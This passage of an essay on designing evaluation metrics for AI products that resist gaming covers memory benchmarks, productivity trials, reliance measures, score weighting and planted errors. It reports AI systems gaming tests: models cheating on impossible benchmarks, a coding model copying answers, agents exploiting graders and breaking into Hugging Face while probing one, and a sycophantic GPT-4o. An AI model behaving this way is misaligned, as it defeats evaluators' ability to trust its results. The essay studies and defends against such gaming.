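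That contrast mixes memory with the difficulty of the task. A trip in which every traveller has conditions about the others' plans would be hard to arrange even with perfect notes, and agents that received their whole history word for word also failed. MemUse isolates the problem better because it compares answering questions about facts with using those same facts, with the same model and context. Scores on LoCoMo also aren't close to the maximum for every model. Sumida and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini answered 69.7% of its questions correctly with the full history.

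LoCoMo scores are also less exact than they look. Rathi and colleagues cite an audit that found the answer key was wrong for 99 of 1,540 questions. One automatic judge in the audit accepted about 63% of deliberately wrong but on-topic answers. A developer who can choose the judge can therefore raise a recall score without changing the memory system.

An action measure can't be used to distinguish between systems when nearly all of them fail. In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their own company's memory system with three alternatives. Theirs had the highest average success rate, 20.5% against 13.6% for the next best, but no system completed any trip. The plans met between 27% and 53% of the conditions travellers added, and the system that simply kept the whole history in the prompt scored highest. Partial credit like this helps developers see progress,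 but it may not matter to a group that still can't all travel together.

These benchmarks suggest a better allergy test. The user mentions a nut allergy in one session. Weeks later, without mentioning the allergy again, they ask the assistant to order a curry that comes with cashews unless the customer asks for none. The evaluator also runs the same request with the allergy deleted from the history. If the assistant leaves out the cashews in both cases, it may be avoiding nuts for everyone, so the evaluator can't conclude that it remembered the allergy.

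This comparison needs a simulated restaurant because an evaluator can't delete a real customer's allergy record as a test. The simulation is somewhat less realistic than a core task, but it can show that memory caused the action. Checking a sample of real orders as well would show whether the same behaviour appears in ordinary use.

### What people understand and what they can do

Researchers can test whether people understand an AI system by asking them what a term means or what the system would do in a given case. They can also ask people to explain the system in their own words, or watch what people do with it.

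In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used all of these with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The participants worked with FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies to different groups. One task was to pick an attribute, such as age, and name the worst-off group.

Fact questions are the easiest to pass without understanding, especially in multiple-choice form, because people can recognise or guess the answer. Verheyden and colleagues gave them only 16% of the marks, with 36% for predictions and 48% for explanations. A prediction requires people to apply what they know to a case, but it also directs their attention. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with meals, results from a prediction task didn't carry over to people's own decisions.

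Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group. But the median score on the understanding test was only 43% after using the dashboard. Time spent on the task predicted who found the bias, but neither test scores nor people's confidence in their understanding did. People could succeed without understanding the fairness measures because the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst, much as a recall question shows which fact to retrieve.

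Whether this is a problem depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If a company wants its staff to notice that older applicants see fewer vacancies, a dashboard that makes this obvious is enough, and nobody needs to define statistical parity. But if they will also decide which kind of fairness should govern hiring, the task was too easy. A better test might be to have them choose between two algorithms, where the one with the higher overall score treats similar candidates inconsistently.

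People's own ratings of how well they understood would have been a worse measure of understanding than either test. The ratings correlated only weakly with their scores (0.26) and more strongly with their prior familiarity with fairness metrics (0.51). Seven people named the page showing possible causes of bias as the most helpful, but only two of them used it for the task it was designed for.

Counting clicks and hovers didn't help either. They predicted neither kind of understanding, perhaps because curious and confused people both hover over the explanations. An action is informative only if people who have the quality being measured do it more than people who don't.

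### How much faster developers think they are

People can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

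Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, so an evaluator who relied on their estimates would have got even the direction of the effect wrong. Experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers also supplied the measured times, by recording how long they spent on each task. They erred in comparing their work with work they hadn't done. People can usually say roughly how long a task took, but to say how much AI helped, they must also imagine doing the same task without it. The coin flip made this imagined comparison unnecessary. Because developers defined each task before the flip, they also couldn't appear more productive by splitting one change into several.

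The 19% slowdown applies to tools from early 2025, and METR later had difficulty updating it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. From the full results, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, because their intervals run from large savings to a 9% slowdown.

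METR considers even these figures unreliable because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its own estimates of the speedup are too low because they leave out the tasks where AI helps most.

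A newer design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't choose the work, so this design gives up the core-task provision, but it makes the comparison between models much cleaner.

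Surveys still produce larger numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense if people use AI for extras, such as a data dashboard, that would have taken days by hand but weren't worth that much time. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

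### Trust and reliance

Asking people about trust has the same weakness as asking them about time saved. Trust is an attitude that people can report, while reliance is what they do with a system's output, such as accepting, checking or overruling it. Researchers sometimes combine the two, as in an earlier classification, described in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, that puts "User Trust and Reliance" in a single category.

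Trust and reliance need to be kept separate because people can trust an AI more while relying on it less appropriately. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, the explanation that people trusted slightly more also left them worse at overruling the AI's mistakes.

Measuring reliance also takes more than an acceptance rate. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. One user accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 80 answers at random, about 64 of them right and 16 wrong. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, and both might give the assistant four stars for trust. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to know which answers were right and score each user's decisions on both the right and the wrong ones.

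Giving a statement real consequences can make it more informative. In a survey, METR asked people how much salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. Because nobody had to give up any money, some respondents named more than their estimated pay. METR suggests that a future survey could take away some respondents' access for a month, which would give them a reason to answer carefully. But this would measure how much people want the tools, and the developers in the 2025 trial might well have paid to keep tools that were slowing them down.

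### When counting actions misleads

Companies can also inflate measures of user actions. If an evaluator measures the share of users who open a source before accepting an answer, the company can open the source automatically or disable the accept button until the user clicks the source. The share will approach 100% even if nobody reads more than before. The evaluator could switch off these features for a random group of users, or count how often people reject an answer that its source contradicts.

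Some defaults are legitimate, however. If an app automatically removes nuts from an allergic customer's order, the customer is safer, and the app shouldn't score lower because the customer didn't have to remember to ask. A default is a problem only when the evaluator wants to know what users can do themselves, as with staff who are supposed to oversee an AI system.

Actions can also increase without producing more of what people want. Becker and colleagues warn that lines of code are a bad measure of productivity because AI can lengthen code without making it do anything more. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but didn't release correspondingly more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern in data from 718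 firms. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A metric that counted only the amount of code would overstate the benefit, even if nobody gamed it. Evaluators should measure something as close as possible to what users get.

Sometimes the right action is to do nothing. When Luke brought up earlier conversations unprompted, users continued the topic only 30% of the time. Luke asked one user about a child's day, and the user replied that they had had a serious fight with their wife. In the eight rated cases where Luke's reminder was badly timed, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's average. Eight cases are very few, but a metric that counted how often an assistant mentions the past would reward interruptions.

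Users can also have good reasons not to act. Suppose checking an answer takes two minutes, one answer in a hundred is wrong, and a mistake takes half an hour to fix. Checking then saves 0.3 minutes on average, so a sensible user doesn't check. If a mistake took ten hours to fix, checking would save six minutes on average and be worthwhile. Counting every unchecked answer as a failure would push companies to nag users about trivial things, so the metric should count checking only where a mistake would be serious enough to justify it.

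The action provision doesn't work for qualities that only the person can report. Someone who feels that a health chatbot talked down to them may keep using it because they can't get a doctor's appointment, so a log of visits won't show how they felt. Even MemUse needed satisfaction ratings to find that better recall wasn't making users happier. METR also defends surveys as a cheap way to learn things that other methods can't show.

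Evaluators can make self-reports more reliable by asking only about things people can know. Users know whether they felt respected, but they usually don't know how long their work would have taken without AI. A company can still game their answers with a flattering model or a well-timed question, so the evaluator should decide when to ask.

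## Which other rules make a metric harder to game?

If a company doesn't know when the evaluator will survey its users, it can't make a special effort just beforehand. Evaluators can hide other things for the same reason, such as the test cases or how much each measure counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would have to study every part of a subject if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test.

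### Hidden and random weights

People can game a metric when they know its weights, as law schools have done with the *U.S. News* rankings. The magazine publishes its formula, and Ederer and colleagues report that some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise the median test score of the rest, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

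In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to balance two tasks, but the worker finds one easier and only the worker knows which. Pay rises in proportion to the measured results. If the employer announces equal weights for the two tasks, the worker does only the easier one. Ederer and colleagues prove that even a menu of such contracts, with the weights announced in advance, can't get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. But if the employer sets the weights by a coin toss and reveals the result only after the work is done, a worker who dislikes risk enough will do some of each task.

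Suppose a product team has ten weeks, and each week adds either 3 points to an assistant's speed score or 2 points to its advice score. The evaluator will count only one score, chosen by a coin toss. If the team spends all ten weeks on speed, it gets 30 or 0, which is 15 on average. If it spends four weeks on speed and six on advice, it gets 12 either way. A team that cares only about the average would spend all ten weeks on speed, while a team that would lose a certificate by scoring 0 would choose the certain 12.

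So hiding the weights depends on workers disliking risk, which also makes it expensive, because they want more pay to accept a riskier contract. Ederer and colleagues find that announcing the weights is better if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough, if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance between the tasks. Hiding them is better if, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task.

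This is a serious limitation for AI, because ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average reward. If a developer changes the metric's weights at random during training, the model still learns whatever scores best on average. Random weights may discourage a cautious company from gaming the metric, but they won't by themselves stop training from favouring whichever measure is easiest to raise.

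Hidden test questions work whatever a developer's attitude to risk, because it can't prepare answers to questions it has never seen. But Manheim warns that metrics tend not to stay secret. People work out what is being measured by watching who gets rewarded, and officials whose own performance depends on the results may leak the details. He thinks secret metrics work best if evaluators use them once and then change them, as examiners do with exam papers, though knowing the usual types of question still helps the people being tested. A company that can submit many versions of a product, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, can learn a secret rule quickly, so evaluators who rely on secrecy should limit how often anyone can submit.

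Another option is to settle part of the metric after the work is done, for example by dropping a measure that companies have clearly gamed. This can look unfair, and it delays feedback. It also lets a dishonest evaluator choose weights that favour a friend. Manheim suggests giving the decision to someone who isn't directly involved, or setting up a lottery in advance that will determine the weights.

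### What the system should be told

Hiding a metric's weights is different from hiding its goal. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) shows that a lot can go wrong when a model doesn't know what counts as success.

In Bronder's experiment, the language model GLM-5.2 played a text adventure in which it searched a network of sites on a limited budget. It could stop at any time and declare its quest complete, unreachable or incomplete. The program would end the game as a win as soon as the model found the right site and registered it with the right token, so whenever the model stopped and declared the quest complete, it was wrong.

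In some games, Bronder added one sentence to the opening message to explain that only registering the site with its token would complete the quest, and that declaring it complete would achieve nothing. The model played the same six solvable versions of the game about ten times each, with and without this sentence.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid games | 59 | 58 |
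| Games where the model stopped and gave a verdict | 43 | 10 |
| False verdicts | 18 | 0 |
| Games where the model tried to register the site | 4 | 42 |
| Wins | 0 | 0 |

Part of the improvement came from the model giving fewer verdicts, which left fewer chances to be wrong, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. If each verdict had still been as likely to be false as before (18 in 43) and the games were independent, the chance of ten in a row without a false one would have been only about 0.4%. However, all ten verdicts must have been "incomplete", because the other two possible verdicts would have been false in these games. The scoring could never mark "incomplete" as false, so the ten verdicts aren't strong evidence of good judgement.

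The change in the model's behavior is clearer. When told what success required, it usually attempted it, though it never succeeded. An evaluator who saw only the games without the sentence might have called the model dishonest, when much of the problem was that nobody had told it what counted as completing the quest. The experiment covers one model in one invented world, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

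The answers the model could choose from also mattered. In an earlier round, the model could say only that the quest was complete or unreachable, and it did so in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder also allowed "incomplete" on the same maps, the model chose it in 28 of 40 games and gave one of the two stronger verdicts in 7. The rounds took place at different times, so something else may have changed too. It still seems sensible to let a system report that it hasn't finished, as long as the evaluator also checks whether it had enough information to say more, because otherwise a system could avoid every mistake by always answering "incomplete".

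In Ederer and colleagues' model, the worker knows what both tasks are and how to do them well, but not how much each one counts. Bronder's model wasn't told what the task was. This suggests that evaluators should explain what counts as success but hide which cases they will check. For example, the developer of a dinner-ordering assistant should know that the assistant will be judged on whether customers get meals that are safe and worth eating, but not which customers or dishes the evaluator will look at.

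Disclosure was also safe in Bronder's game because the criterion was the quest itself, and the model had no easier way to meet it. But in MemUse, telling the model to mention specific details raised its memory scores even when it had only a summary. If a metric has an easy shortcut, explaining the metric may also reveal it. The evaluator should then fix the metric, since companies will probably find the shortcut eventually anyway.

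### Averages and separate minimums

Evaluators often combine several measures, because a trick that raises one may not raise another. But if they average the scores, a very high score on a gamed measure can hide a failure on another.

Suppose two assistants take dinner orders. One scores 74 out of 100 for both user satisfaction and order accuracy. The other flatters its users, so it scores 98 for satisfaction but only 54 for accuracy. The second assistant has the higher average, 76 against 74, even though it gets nearly half of its orders wrong.

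Ederer and colleagues use a formula for the value of balanced work that an evaluator can borrow to give the lower score more weight:

combined score = (δ × lower score + higher score) / (δ + 1).

If δ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As δ grows, the combined score approaches the lower of the two.

| Weight on the lower score (δ) | Honest assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 74 | 76 |
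| 3 | 74 | 65 |
| Only the lower score counts | 74 | 54 |

In this example, the honest assistant ranks higher when δ exceeds 1.2. The evaluator could also require a minimum of, say, 60 on each measure, which the flattering assistant would not meet. Neither rule requires the evaluator to know that flattery caused the high satisfaction score. By contrast, a correction for a particular trick, like Chatbot Arena's style adjustment, works only if someone has already identified the trick.

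Counting only the lower score would also solve the problem of the team with ten weeks, without secrecy. The team's best plan would be four weeks on speed and six on advice, giving 12 on both, even if it didn't mind risk. The rule should therefore also work better in training than random weights. Ederer and colleagues note that, for any contract based on a coin toss, there is an openly announced one that gives the worker the same incentives and costs the employer less. They don't pursue such contracts because pay would no longer rise in proportion to results, which could make the contracts hard to describe and understand. Counting only the lower score is easy to explain, though it isn't the exact contract in their argument.

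The main disadvantage of separate minimums is that good products fail more often by chance. Suppose a product deserves 75 on each of five measures, the minimum for each is 70, and the errors in the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the product passes all five only 42% of the time. If the evaluator required an average of 70 instead, the product would pass about 99% of the time. Collecting four times as much data halves the standard deviation and raises the chance of passing all five minimums to 89%. An evaluator with little data should therefore set few minimums, or set them well below the level it expects from a good product.

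A minimum also gives companies no reason to improve once they have passed it, and a limit can turn into a target. Manheim describes how, after regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to keep their crews as close to the cap as possible. He suggests that some crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours.

Adding measures doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them. As Manheim points out, testing more subjects doesn't better protect a school against pupils who cheat on tests. Flattery would probably raise an assistant's ratings for helpfulness, warmth and trust, so it would be better to combine one of these ratings with a check on whether the assistant got the order right.

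### Testing the scoring before anyone else does

Before using a metric, an evaluator should find out what score a system gets for doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a system could pass tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, without doing anything. This can happen when a customer asks for a refund that the rules don't allow, because an agent that has crashed leaves the account unchanged, just as one that correctly refuses does.

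Such a test makes other scores easier to interpret. If a system that does nothing scores 40% and a product scores 70%, the product has achieved only half of the possible improvement. The evaluator can also try a system that gives everyone the same friendly reply, or one that lists every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues found that listing every possible answer could also pass some τ-bench tasks. For a measure of user experience, it makes sense to give some users a version of the product with the same design but the new feature switched off. If they are as satisfied as the users who have the feature, the evaluator probably can't learn much about the feature from the ratings. These checks take little effort and should be routine.

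A metric can also include impossible tasks, because any system that passes one must have cheated or benefited from a scoring error. NIST, the US standards agency, mentions a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic that created impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

A system that does nothing won't find a loophole that takes some skill to exploit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that looks for such loopholes. An AI coding agent studied how a benchmark assigns scores, searched it for eight kinds of flaw, and then tried to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The agent could use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal test.

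BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Many of the flaws came from letting the agent affect its own grading, for instance by running the grader in the same environment as the agent. In other cases, the agent could access the answers, or the grader accepted work that only resembled a solution.

Wang and colleagues then used the tool to repair benchmarks, alternating between attacks and fixes. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, the share of tasks that BenchJack could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. For two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it fell to zero within three rounds. A more capable attacker might still find flaws that BenchJack missed, so evaluators should repeat the process as models improve.

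These repairs fit the view of the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and he has studied why they have driven progress despite their flaws. The magazine gives the example of ImageNet, an image recognition test on which a neural network beat the other methods by a wide margin in 2012, which helped start the deep learning boom. A benchmark with imperfect scores can apparently still point a whole field in a useful direction, although ImageNet's success doesn't show that today's agent benchmarks will do the same.

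BenchJack is designed for benchmarks scored by software. If users assign the scores, the evaluator can ask a team to raise them as much as possible without improving the product. Manheim's "pre-gaming", which only requires imagining such tricks, takes less effort but depends on how inventive the designers are.

### Reading the logs

A loophole doesn't show that anyone has used it. To find out, an evaluator has to look at what systems did during the test.

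In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating. They distinguish two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, a model accesses information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a solution posted online. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

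| Test | Kind of cheating | Share of logs where cheating produced a passing result (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (exploiting known security flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

BenchJack got a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified without solving any of the tasks, yet CAISI found successful cheating in well under 1% of its logs from the same benchmark. CAISI's figures are lower bounds, since its tool may have missed some cases, but they are so low that most of the models' successes were probably legitimate.

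That doesn't hold for every model. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the software's own history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. Comparing models by score alone would be unfair to those that don't copy, and NIST makes the same point about models that follow the intent of their instructions.

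NIST also argues that a test's validity doesn't depend on whether the model meant to cheat or understood that it was cheating. This should make reviewing easier, because checking whether a system did the task is usually simpler than working out what it intended.

Reading a random sample of logs is a poor way to find rare cheating. If 0.3% of sessions contain cheating, an evaluator who reads 100 random logs has a 74% chance of finding none, and would need to read about 1,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. It's more efficient to start with the logs where cheating would have improved the score, such as surprisingly quick successes. For a measure of user experience, these would include the conversations with the highest ratings. The evaluator should still read some random logs to estimate how common cheating is.

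Reading logs can also reveal errors in the scoring. In one of Bronder's games, the model playing wrote, "But I do not halt yet." A second model, which translated the player's messages into moves, recorded that the player had stopped and had declared the quest complete with 75% confidence. In one series, 11 of 256 recorded verdicts were not clearly the player's own, and 10 of those 11 wrongly declared the quest complete, which made the player look more overconfident than it was.

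AI makes it possible to review large numbers of logs, but it isn't always reliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts and run experiments. They warned that the AI agents helping with the analysis were often unreliable. Developers should be careful about training a model to satisfy the log reader, because the reader's verdict then becomes another metric to game.

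It's better to prevent cheating where possible. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic grader worked, and that they wrongly believed it included a check that did not exist. If a system will go that far, telling it to leave the grader alone isn't enough. The evaluator should run the grader out of the system's reach and start it only after the system has finished. Hamin and Edelman also recommend clear rules in the task itself and common standards for which tools agents may use. Clear rules help honest systems avoid accidental violations, and common standards make results from different evaluators easier to compare.

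The evaluator can't keep a human grader out of reach in the same way, because users have to talk to the assistant before they rate it. But the evaluator can collect the ratings outside the company's app, so the company can't choose who sees the question or delete the answers. It can also look for conversations in which the assistant asks for a good rating.

### Measuring again later

Sometimes a system does well on the real task but leaves the person worse off later. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found this in a field experiment on school mathematics, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

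Some students practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version with instructions designed to protect learning, which, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, gave hints without directly giving away the answer. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than a third group with no AI, and those with the tutor version did 127% better.

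Then the students took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised alone. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to students relying on the chatbot too much. The tutor version largely avoided the harm, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those who had practised alone, despite having scored much higher in practice.

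The practice scores measured actions during a core task, because students were solving real problems in their schoolwork. The scores were still misleading because the purpose of practice is to learn, and learning shows up only afterwards. An evaluator who used them would have ranked both chatbots above working alone. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worst, and those who had used the tutor did no better than those who had worked alone.

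More recent research supports the same conclusion. FutureEd's *From the Field* places a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning," in a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. FutureEd adds that the paper doesn't settle how much students use AI or how much harm it does.

An exam without AI matters if people will sometimes have to work without the system or are supposed to catch its mistakes. It isn't necessary for an assistant that orders dinner, because users don't need to get better at that task. For other products, the right delayed measure might be whether the advice turned out to be correct or whether the customer had to contact support again the following week.

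Delayed measures are harder to game than a rating at the end of a conversation, because the company has to produce an effect that lasts. But a team that releases a new version every week can't wait three months for each result. Manheim discusses the same tradeoff in safety metrics for self-driving vehicles, where early indicators usually have a less clear causal link to the outcome that matters. An evaluator could use a quick measure for everyday decisions and follow a random sample of users for longer, to check that the quick measure still predicts how things turn out for them.

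A company could also improve its reported figure by losing its unhappy users early. Suppose 1,000 people start using a health assistant, and three months later the evaluator can reach only 300 of them, of whom 80% say it helped. The true share could be anywhere between 24%, if it helped none of the others, and 94%, if it helped all of them. The evaluator should therefore choose the sample at the start, report how many people dropped out, and compare the sample with people who never had the product.

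### Putting less pressure on the score

Each of these rules takes money or time, and Manheim recommends spending in proportion to how important a metric is and how likely people are to manipulate it. A team that uses a satisfaction score to choose the colour of a button can probably skip all of them. If the score decides whether a medical chatbot stays on the market, hidden cases, separate minimums, log review and delayed outcomes all seem justified.

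He also warns against closing every loophole by prescribing how people should work. If a school measures how many hours teachers spend in class, they may spend too little time preparing lessons. The school could also require a fixed number of hours of preparation, but teachers would then lose the freedom to decide what helps their pupils most. Similarly, if an evaluator required an assistant to ask three questions before giving advice, users with simple problems would have to answer them for no reason, so it is usually better to check the advice itself.

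Human judgement can help where no formula measures a quality well. Programmers who review each other's work, for example, may notice that a colleague writes code quickly but carelessly. But people can flatter their reviewers, and reviews take time away from other work. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but those doubts would have helped only if the company had given them enough weight to stop the release.

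Finally, an evaluator can reduce the incentive to game a metric by attaching fewer consequences to it. Manheim compares some measures to a noise from a car engine, from which the driver can tell that something is wrong but not what. A sudden fall in satisfaction can likewise be a reason to investigate, even if satisfaction would be a bad basis for bonuses or training. But it can be hard to keep a measure for that use alone. Researchers found a British reading test for young children useful for identifying those at risk of reading difficulties, and the government turned it into a way of holding schools and teachers to account.

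## How would one write such a metric, and how could it still be gamed?

Suppose a company has an assistant that reads employees' receipts and fills in their expense claims, and an evaluator wants to know whether employees catch its mistakes. The simplest metric is a one-question quiz on whether the assistant can make mistakes, scored as the share of employees who answer yes.

The company can push that score close to 100% by putting a banner that reads "This assistant can make mistakes" above every claim. It may hardly need the banner, because most people would pass the quiz before seeing the product. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the US, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*).

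They could then submit a wrong claim anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from checking the answer and relying on it. The quiz covers only scepticism. In the studies the paper reviews, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects on what people did. In one, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice.

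### Planting errors

A better metric counts the mistakes that people correct. The assistant's own mistakes may be rare and hard to find, so the evaluator inserts known ones, or *planted errors*, into employees' real claims. For example, the evaluator changes a $34 taxi fare to $43. The employee counts as catching the error if the claim they submit has the right fare. Ticking a box, opening the receipt, or saying in a later survey that something looked wrong doesn't count.

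Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine's software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag, then records whether the security officer spots it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher at spotting them had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through security. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure how well people find real ones, although these officers were trained to look for threats and did so as their job.

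*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting errors in the work of AI agents to test the people who supervise them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tried something similar with an AI system that grades teaching videos. Twelve experts rated 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores.

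The experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. But they had given their ratings first, so an expert who noticed a bad AI score could ignore it. The study therefore measured whether experts noticed errors, but couldn't show whether they would have corrected them. The expense claim is a stricter test because the wrong fare goes through unless the employee changes it.

The source of the planted errors also matters. Suppose the assistant highlights amounts in which it has low confidence. If the evaluator changes the fare from $34 to $43 after the assistant has finished, the $43 won't be highlighted, because the assistant had high confidence in the original amount. A helpful feature will then look useless. It is fairer to reuse mistakes the assistant has really made, with their original highlighting.

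### Subtracting false rejections

The company can still game this version by putting a warning on every line: "This amount may be wrong. Please enter it yourself." Employees who type in every amount will correct almost every planted error, but the assistant will no longer save them any work. The airport measure has the same flaw. The system in Buser and colleagues' study didn't provide usable data on false alarms, so an officer who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score despite causing a very long queue.

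The evaluator can close the gap by subtracting the correct items that people reject:

score = (planted errors corrected / planted errors shown) − (correct items rejected / correct items shown).

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Ordinary design | Blanket warning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Correct amounts rejected | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.30 |

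Without the subtraction, the blanket warning would have scored higher, 90% to 60%. With it, someone who rejects everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and someone who accepts everything also scores 0. Someone who rejects amounts at random scores 0 on average, however often they reject. To score well, people have to tell wrong amounts from right ones. Medical statisticians judge diagnostic tests by the same difference, which they call Youden's index. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes a similar measure for AI advice, the "reliance slope", which measures how much people's acceptance of advice depends on whether it is correct.

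Real warnings may work differently from the invented one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a fixed reminder to verify a language model's advice, in an experiment with about 400 people. On questions from a law school admission test, people who saw the reminder followed less of the bad advice and more of the good advice. The reminder didn't help when they had to estimate quantities. A warning that points to the riskiest items may be more useful. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people got better at catching errors in three kinds of task when they knew where the AI tended to fail.

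The choice of formula can also make a metric favour the wrong design. One of the measures in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. In the invented figures, employees using the ordinary design accept 90% of correct amounts and 40% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.25. With the blanket warning they accept 40% and 10%, so the worse design gets the higher ratio, 4. The experiment also reported the two rates separately, which prevents this mistake and is good practice with any combined score.

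Subtraction treats the two rates as equally important, which isn't always right. The evaluator can multiply the second rate by a weight *w*. In this example, the blanket warning scores higher if *w* is below 0.6. A sensible weight depends on how common wrong amounts are and how bad it is to miss one compared with rejecting a correct amount. If one amount in 50 is wrong, employees see 49 correct amounts for every wrong one. If missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct amount, *w* is 49/10 = 4.9, and the ordinary design scores much higher. If missing an error is a hundred times as bad, *w* is 0.49, and the blanket warning scores 0.61 to the ordinary design's 0.55. It may therefore be right to make people check everything when the amounts are drug doses. The evaluator should choose the weight before seeing any results.

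### How many planted errors are enough?

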